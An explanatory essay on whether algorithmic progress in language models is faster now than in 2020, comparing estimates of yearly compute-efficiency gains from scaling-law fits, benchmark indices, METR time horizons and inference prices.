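# Whether algorithmic progress in language models is faster now than in 2020

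## What algorithmic progress is and what "faster" means

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. It comes from better training methods and better data. A company can use it to match last year's result with far less computation, or to train a better model with the same amount. Most researchers who try to measure this progress estimate that the computation needed falls several-fold a year. Whether it is falling faster now than around 2020 is much less clear. The answer affects forecasts of how soon small developers will match today's leading models, and of how quickly AI would improve if AI systems took over AI research.

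### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers tune until the network predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this tuning takes, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

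Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and other material, which gives it general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it worked examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They also teach it to reason through a problem in writing before it answers. According to the same survey, the gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This complicates any measure that counts only training, because a model that writes out long reasoning takes more computation to run, and part of an apparent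 saving may be computation that has moved from training to use.

Scaling laws describe how results improve as training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. When they matched model size and data sensibly to the compute budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The exponent was fitted to one set of experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions because the exponent differs between training regimes.

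A small drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent, with each equal step up costing ten times as much as the one before. That is why people in this field talk about compute in multiples, and why they treat a method that saves two-thirds of the operations as the same gain whether the training run is large or small.

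### Compute multipliers and effective compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) borrowed an idea from older parts of computer science, where researchers compare sorting methods by how much work each needs to sort the same list. They held performance fixed and counted how many operations later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on a standard collection of pictures. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet.

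An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given result. If the old method needs 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some score and a new method needs 3 × 10²³, the multiplier is 3. If the developer uses the full 9 × 10²³ FLOP with the new method, the model will be as good as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. The model's effective compute is then 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by all the multipliers accumulated so far.

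Amodei says AI companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. Two small multipliers and one medium one together make 1.2 × 1.2 × 2, or nearly 2.9, if they don't interfere with each other. They may well interfere, and Hernandez and Brown warn that gains can combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Gains from algorithms multiply with gains from hardware and spending in the same way. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with some reason, since it applies a saving measured on one image task to Go, video games and language.

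Better training data counts as algorithmic progress under this definition, although people don't ordinarily call a cleaner set of documents an algorithm. For that reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in a February 2026 newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Cheaper or faster chips do not count, so savings in operations can differ widely from savings in money. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in operations for one image-recognition target, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target 184-fold. The dollar figure also reflected better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware. Amodei's usage is somewhat looser than the FLOP definition, because he also counts a more efficient way of running a model on its chips as a multiplier.

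A single multiplier also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run, but some methods save more at larger sizes. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, gives the example of a hypothetical innovation that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two on a tiny network and a factor of ten on a gigantic one. Effective compute is still a useful shorthand, but estimates of it need to include the size of the training run.

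### From a yearly factor to a halving time

Some researchers report progress as a yearly factor ("three times a year") and others as the time in which the required compute halves. With a yearly factor g, the requirement after t months is the original requirement divided by g^(t/12). It has halved when g^(t/12) equals 2, which gives

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor).

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total saving after five years |
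|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | about 16 months | 13 times |
| 3 | about 7.6 months | 243 times |
| 4 | 6 months | 1,024 times |
| 10 | about 3.6 months | 100,000 times |

Halving times make differences in the rate of progress look small. If the yearly efficiency gain rises from 3 to 4 times, the halving time shortens by only about a month and a half, but after five years the total saving in compute is about four times as large.

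The AlexNet result, which is about image classifiers rather than language models, has been stated in several ways. Hernandez and Brown gave it as a factor of 44 over seven years and as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives it as a 97.7 per cent reduction. As a yearly factor it is 1.68, the figure Amodei quotes for 2020. Claims that look different can also turn out to be close when converted to the same unit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three published figures for language models, which are equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months.

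The formula gives misleading results when applied over too short a period. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that carelessly annualizing this difference would give a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. The two models came from different companies with different practices, so the month between their releases doesn't measure how long the efficiency gain took.

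### Three things "faster" can mean

Algorithmic progress has become faster only if the yearly improvement factor has grown, say from 2 to 3 to 4. A constant factor already produces exponential improvement. At 3 times a year, a fixed training budget is worth 3 times as much after one year, 9 times after two, 27 after three and 81 after four. The gain is larger each year, but the rate of progress is the same. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, progress at a constant rate is a straight line, which steepens if the rate grows.

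*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a constant exponential trend to models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Because the fit assumes a constant rate, this figure cannot by itself show whether progress accelerated.

A factor can stay steady because research effort is growing. Hernandez and Brown cite work on computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

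People who say that AI progress has sped up do not always have the yearly factor in mind. They may mean that models are becoming more capable at a quicker pace overall, whatever the cause, or that researchers are making more discoveries. These can come apart, and a simple equation shows how. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then modelled the score as

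capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability a given multiple of compute adds, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly factor is e^(Δb/k). Capability grows through both terms, so it can accelerate because companies are building larger training runs, even if b rises no faster than before.

The following example covers three periods at a hypothetical company whose models gain ten points on a capability scale for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

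| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries a year | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Multiplier of each | 1.2 | about 1.1 | 5 |
| Yearly factor from algorithms | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 3 times | 10 times | none |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 9 times | 30 times | 5 times |
| Capability gained a year | 9.5 points | 14.8 points | 7 points |

Algorithmic progress is equally fast in the early and middle periods, even though the company's models improve 50% faster in the middle period and its researchers make twice as many discoveries. The models improve faster because the training runs are larger, and the discoveries are smaller on average. In the late period, the company has run out of new chips, and capability rises more slowly than in either earlier period. The researchers make one discovery a year instead of twelve, but it is large enough that algorithmic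 progress is faster than ever. Whether the company has sped up therefore depends on whether one measures capability, the number of discoveries or algorithmic progress.

Counting discoveries is also a poor guide because the gains from old ones can keep growing. If an improvement saves more compute at larger scales, a company that trains bigger models will measure a growing saving without any new ideas.

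The yearly factor also depends less on how ability is scored. To estimate it, we only need to find two equally capable models and compare the compute used to train them. Showing that capability is accelerating requires a scale on which a ten-point gain means as much at the top as at the bottom, and test scores aren't guaranteed to work that way.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms, for a given growth in compute.

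Catch-up is much easier to measure than frontier progress, because it takes release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring how much 2026 methods improve on 2020 methods at the frontier requires knowing what the 2020 methods would have achieved with a 2026 budget, and nobody trained that model. Researchers usually estimate its performance by training a family of small models with the old methods, fitting a scaling law, and extrapolating.

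Hernandez and Brown recognized that their measure left out the efficiency gains that come with a new capability. AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, and they measured progress only from AlexNet onward, so the factor of 44 excludes any compute it saved compared with enlarging older systems to reach the same accuracy. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, might easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. They thought the gains that come with a new capability are probably larger than the ones that follow it.

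Catch-up can also outpace progress at the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Ho describes for Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. But someone has to train the teacher first, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art. Scher adds that the first company to reach a capability shows everyone else that it can be done, and its methods may leak. Followers in 2026 have far stronger models to learn from than followers in 2020 had, so the catch-up rate could have risen a good deal since then even if frontier methods were improving no faster.

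## Estimates of the yearly rate, 2020 to 2026

The question in its present form comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay. He mentioned a 2020 paper by his team that estimated the gain from algorithmic progress at about 1.68 times a year, wrote that the rate had "probably sped up significantly since", and guessed that it was now "maybe ~4x/year".

Amodei gave no data for his guess of 4 times a year, but it deserves some weight because he runs a company that measures its own compute multipliers. His two numbers may not cover the same things, though. He said that the 1.68 excludes hardware and "efficiency", by which he probably means how fully a model uses its chips. He later treated 4 times a year as the trend in the cost of training a model of a given quality, and used it to argue that V3, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was on trend at best. Training costs also fall when chips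 get cheaper, so some of the gap between 1.68 and 4 may arise because the 4 includes more kinds of saving.

### The 2020 figure measures image recognition

The 1.68 is Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, written as a yearly factor. They retrained the image classifiers they compared, mostly with default settings, and small choices changed the result. Smoothing the schedule that controls the size of the adjustments during training often made newer designs two to four times as efficient. AlexNet had come within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. The yearly factor would hardly have changed (1.6 instead of 1.7), because the difference is spread over seven years.

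The same paper has a figure for language, which Amodei did not mention. On a standard English-to-French translation task, the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, matched a 2014 system with 61 times fewer operations. Over three years that is just under 4 times a year, the same as Amodei's guess for 2025, so there is no speed-up if we compare language with language.

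That comparison is also weak, because it uses two models and one task and ends on an exceptional advance, which makes the trend steep. Hernandez and Brown listed the small number of data points among their study's main limitations. But the comparison is at least as good as one between image classifiers from the 2010s and language models from 2025.

Even for images, Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.68 times a year may be low. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) shows that the method behind it depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the target, which can change the estimated pace about tenfold. Old designs can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted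 one statistical model to many classifiers and, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report, found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

### A constant rate fitted to 2012–2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and kept the 231 models for which they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and score on one of three standard collections of text. The score was perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss. Two of the collections come from Wikipedia, and the third is the older Penn Treebank. To stop a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models per paper in the main analysis.

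They then fitted a scaling law with an added term for time. In simplified form it is

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−p·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q·t),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are constants that the fit estimates. Without the two time factors, the loss falls only when developers use more parameters or more text. With them, it also falls as the years pass, and the fit shows how much extra size a year is worth.

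In the preferred fit, α is 0.068, β is 0.040, p is 0.004 and q is 0.036. A year of progress therefore lowers the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(0.004/0.068), about 1.06, and the training text by e^(0.036/0.040), about 2.46. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.06 × 2.46, or about 2.6, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.7 months. The headline median estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 per year, which people usually round to 3.

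*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), by Anson Ho, notes that this approach doesn't require choosing a target score, because the fit in effect averages over all of them. But Ho also notes that it needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The 95 per cent interval for the preferred equation runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. But the authors tried about 90 versions of the equation, and many fitted almost equally well. When they pooled the ten best, the median was still 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A figure of 1.5 months is equivalent to a 256-fold saving every year. In his February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho gives a third interval for the same study, calculated with updated data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year, and keeps the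 central estimate of 3. He also reports that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, but that it made little difference to the numbers.

Another reason for caution is that extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total compute saving of about 22,000 times, but the authors found no saving of even 10,000 times in their data.

The main equation has a single rate for all twelve years. To test whether the rate had changed, Ho, Besiroglu and their colleagues ran a variant that let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but usually only slightly. The difference was large only for 2017, and they had relatively little data from before that year. They concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that the test had too little statistical power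 to rule out a smaller one. It is still the only test among these studies that uses one method and one set of data to look for a change in the algorithmic rate, and the data stop in 2023.

An appendix to the paper shows how easily a false acceleration could appear. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match each of three well-known models fell. The halving time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 6.9 for Gopher and 5.9 for GPT-2, or yearly factors of about 1.7, 3.3 and 4.1. So within one collection of models, changing only the reference model produces estimates that span the range between Amodei's two figures.

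### Estimates from newer models

Later estimates are mostly higher. Their authors use benchmark scores instead of perplexity, and they include models that have had substantial post-training.

Scher made the most direct estimate. He scored models from March 2023 to September 2025 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level. The median reduction was 16-fold a year. An average using weights that Scher set by judgement was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

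Each line passes through only two to eight models, and the slopes range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3's release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to outside estimates. That difference does not reflect a tenfold saving discovered within the week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so a high figure does not depend on those two models.

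He also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40 times a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers and costs more to run, even though it is smaller. After weighing this work against earlier estimates, Scher judges that catch-up progress runs at about 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

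Ho, Denain and colleagues got a lower estimate from similar data. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they estimated k, the gain in capability when compute is multiplied by e. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute does not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

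The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from twelve models. Using only the first Llama generation gives 5 times a year, using only Llama 2 gives 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The intervals for the three generations together run from 1 to 50. The Llama 3.1 value was considered less reliable than the others, but no good reason was found to drop it. Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, gave 9 times a year. Comparing models of equal capability directly, much as Scher did, gave a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

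Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from a different measure of ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI agents fail at it half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length, the time horizon, doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much of the growth training compute could explain, and attributed the rest to algorithms:

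growth in algorithmic efficiency = (growth in time horizon ÷ s) − growth in training compute.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, and s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Based on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, s is estimated at about 0.45. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows roughly 3.3-fold a year, which at that value of s requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithmic progress has to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

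The paper's own estimate is also about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 37. The paper cautions that s comes from only two model families. The estimate agrees well with the older figure of 3, even though it includes some post-training and covers more recent models. It cannot show a speed-up, though, because the paper's theory assumes that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates throughout.

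### What prices add

Prices provide a check that does not depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The paper then estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell, using only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for a set of very hard science questions and by a factor of 11.7 a year for competition mathematics.

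Prices may also fall because of competition and cheaper hardware, so the study tried to remove both effects to isolate algorithmic progress. To remove the effect of competition, it looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which should therefore sell for little more than the cost of the chips. The cost of using these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for the science questions and 4.7 for mathematics. The study then adjusted for hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance drops by 30 per cent a year. This reduced the yearly factors to about 3.2 and 3.3, with 90 per cent intervals of roughly 1.5 to 7 and 1.4 to 8. If Amodei's figure of 4 includes hardware, the same correction reduces it to 2.8.

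This result is less solid than the agreement between the two benchmarks suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those offering the best value for money, the adjusted factor for science questions was 0.85, meaning that costs fell no faster than hardware prices. They think this is because many developers aim at other things, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not cover. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Before any adjustment, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest band.

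Prices also relate to running a model, not training it, and the saving in training could be larger. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to the square root of the compute used to train it. By that rule, a model that costs a third as much to run could take a ninth of the compute to train. But developers often break the rule on purpose by training a small model on much more text than usual, which makes it cheap to run without making it cheap to train. A threefold fall in running costs is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates of improvement in training efficiency.

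An earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2025) was much higher. They found that the price per token at a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Their data begin in April 2023, a year before Gundlach and colleagues' data, so they may include steep price cuts from the technology's first years. Their figures also leave out the growing number of tokens that newer models use, and rest on far fewer models per benchmark. Because falling prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, the fair comparison is with Gundlach and colleagues' unadjusted estimate of 5 to 12, not their adjusted estimate of 3.

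### From 3 to 10

After reviewing most of these studies, Ho wrote in February 2026 that his best guess for the yearly rate was around 10×, counting all training compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Period | Stage | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | All training | Retrained models at fixed accuracy | 1.7 | Not given |
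| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 2014–2017 | All training | Two models compared | 4 | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Amodei | Early 2025 | Not stated | Personal guess | 4 | Not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Growth in task length, less compute | 3.5 | 2–37 |
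| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Combined benchmarks, less compute | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Least compute at each score | 16 to 60 | 2–200 around a guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Use | Prices, less hardware and competition | 3 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho | Early 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The estimates in the table rise from 2 or 3 times a year at the top to 10 or more at the bottom. Ho, who worked on both the 3 and the 10, calls the older figure overly conservative and treats the 10 mainly as a correction. He says only that he is unsure how fast progress was before post-training grew, and that it may have sped up.

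Estimates for training from studies that extend into 2025 range from 3.5 to 60 times a year. This range is much wider than the difference between 3 and 10, even though the studies cover largely the same models. Switching from one method to another could therefore produce a threefold rise or fall in the estimate even if the actual rate had not changed.

The 2024 study scored models on how well they predict encyclopedia articles and other ordinary text, while most later studies use tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. This change should raise the estimates. If a developer adds many worked mathematics problems to the training data, the model will do much better on mathematics tests but hardly any better at predicting Wikipedia, so the older method will miss nearly all of the gain. Much of the gain is real, since people want models that can do mathematics. But some of it comes from tuning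 models to the tests, and Ho thinks this should make us slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates.

Small samples push Scher's figure in particular upwards. At each level he keeps only the models with the lowest compute so far, and for many models the compute is an outside estimate. A model whose compute is greatly underestimated becomes part of the line, while one whose compute is greatly overestimated usually drops out. If the last model on a one-year line used three times its estimated compute, a true rate of 10 times a year appears as 30. Scher corrected several estimates that had distorted his early results, one of which had given 200 times a year. When he kept only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13 times a year.

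#### Post-training

Post-training could account for the whole difference between the older estimate of 3 times a year, which leaves it out, and Ho's estimate of 10. In that case, the rise might be real. Ho found only one general estimate of the yearly improvement in post-training, an informal 3 times a year in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. If pre-training and post-training each improve threefold a year and the gains multiply, the total is 9 times a year, close to Ho's 10. According to Amodei, developers did only a tiny amount of other training on top of pre-training from 2020 to 2023, so post-training can't have added much to the rate in 2020. On these numbers, overall progress has sped up from about 3 to about 9 times a year, while pre-training has improved no faster than before. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its estimate,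 and Ho doubts that the company meant it to be taken seriously.

Leaving out post-training compute has the opposite effect, because it understates the compute that newer models used. For example, a 2023 model might have taken 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it in pre-training. Two years later, another model might match it with 10²² FLOP of pre-training and 10²² FLOP of undisclosed post-training. An outsider who counted only pre-training would calculate a 100-fold reduction in compute, or 10-fold a year. The true reduction would be 50-fold, or about 7-fold a year.

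Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data. If so, the error from leaving it out is negligible. The error was probably also small across the industry at the start of 2025, when Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning but that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. As they do, a series that ignores post-training compute will show faster and faster progress even if the true rate stays the same.

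#### Differences between companies

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a problem that more data would not fix. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good methods. That assumption can be very wrong, as Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Random differences in methods would only add noise, but Whitfill argues that the differences are not random, because a company decides how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small experiments.

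If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, a statistical fit that accounts for size but not methods attributes their whole advantage to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with good methods use less compute than their rivals, the estimate of progress is too high. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating for his own paper and says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, progress of 3 times a year becomes about 1.13 times a year.

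If this bias was the same in 2020 and 2025, both estimates are off in the same direction, and a rise between them could still be real. But there is some reason to think the bias has changed. Amodei credits DeepSeek with genuine innovations and says V3 cost substantially less to train than the American models it came close to. If such cases are more common now than they were around 2020, recent estimates are too high relative to the older ones, and part of the apparent rise is not real.

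#### One comparison from 2020 to 2025

A comparison in Ho's newsletter avoids some of these problems because it uses the same test for a 2020 language model and a 2025 one. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, introduced in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects.

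Because the two models used equal compute, calculating the saving requires an estimate of how much compute the 2020 methods would have needed to reach the newer model's score. Ho estimated this from how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's models that do not write out reasoning, and got a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Over the roughly five years and two months between the two models, that compounds to a total saving of nearly 40 times at the low end and about 4,000 times at the high end.

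The estimate has errors in both directions. OpenAI's larger models were also newer and used better methods, so their scores rise more steeply with compute than they would have with 2020 methods alone. This makes the 2020 methods look better than they were and the compute saving look too small. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of stronger models. Both would make the saving look too large.

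Even a perfect version of this comparison would give only an average rate for the whole period. The average would be 4 times a year if progress were steady, but also if the rate rose evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 times a year in 2020 to 8 in 2025. Telling these apart would require applying the same test to a third model, from around 2022 or 2023, whose training compute is reliably known.

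## Whether faster capability gains since 2024 come from better algorithms

Nobody has run that comparison with a third model, but many capability scores from the years in between show the best models improving faster from about 2024. If training compute was not also growing faster, better algorithms would be the natural explanation.

### Two scales that cover several generations of models

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years. At first nearly every model fails it, then scores climb, and then nearly every model passes, so the slope of the scores changes even if the models improve steadily. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2027 or 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

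To combine benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item response theory, which gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Suppose an old model scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 10 per cent on a hard one, while a new model has taken only the hard test and scores 60 per cent. The old model's results help estimate how much harder the second test is, so both models can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

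To measure METR's time horizons, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model they fitted

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length),

which is zero, meaning even odds, at a length of 2^(α/β). With lengths in minutes, a model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a horizon of 64 minutes and succeeds at about 27 per cent of tasks twice that long. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do. It does not measure how long the model can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

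Both scales can cover models from GPT-4 to the present. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that equal steps don't mean equal progress on any existing scale, so nobody can say whether capability is accelerating. That conclusion seems too strong, given that several scales built in different ways show gains speeding up at about the same time. But the argument is a good reason not to take the measured size of the speedup literally.

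### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The score rose by 8.3 points a year until then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1). In 2,000 random redraws of the data, two lines did better than one 80 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40 per cent, in October 2024.

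The slow period before the break is partly a lull after one exceptional model, GPT-4, which topped the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best score rose by less than two points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo's in April 2024. But progress before GPT-4 had been fast. Epoch AI scores Google's GLaM at 109 in December 2021 and GPT-4 at 126 fifteen months later, a gain of about 13 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. These early scores are rough (the interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116), and much of the gain probably came from compute, since OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. Still, a statistical model with a single break can't represent a fast period, a lull and another fast period, so the comparison with 2023 may make the change look newer than it was.

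Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a stricter test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible enough curve can fit any past data, Epoch fitted each curve to only the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

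Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across those three, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that steepen over time predicted nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size or whether the pace is still rising.

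A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on those conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be easy to miss.

The time-horizon evidence also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times from the two sets.

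| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show horizons doubling faster in recent years, but the change is larger on the new tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have times measured from people doing them, and METR estimated the rest. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

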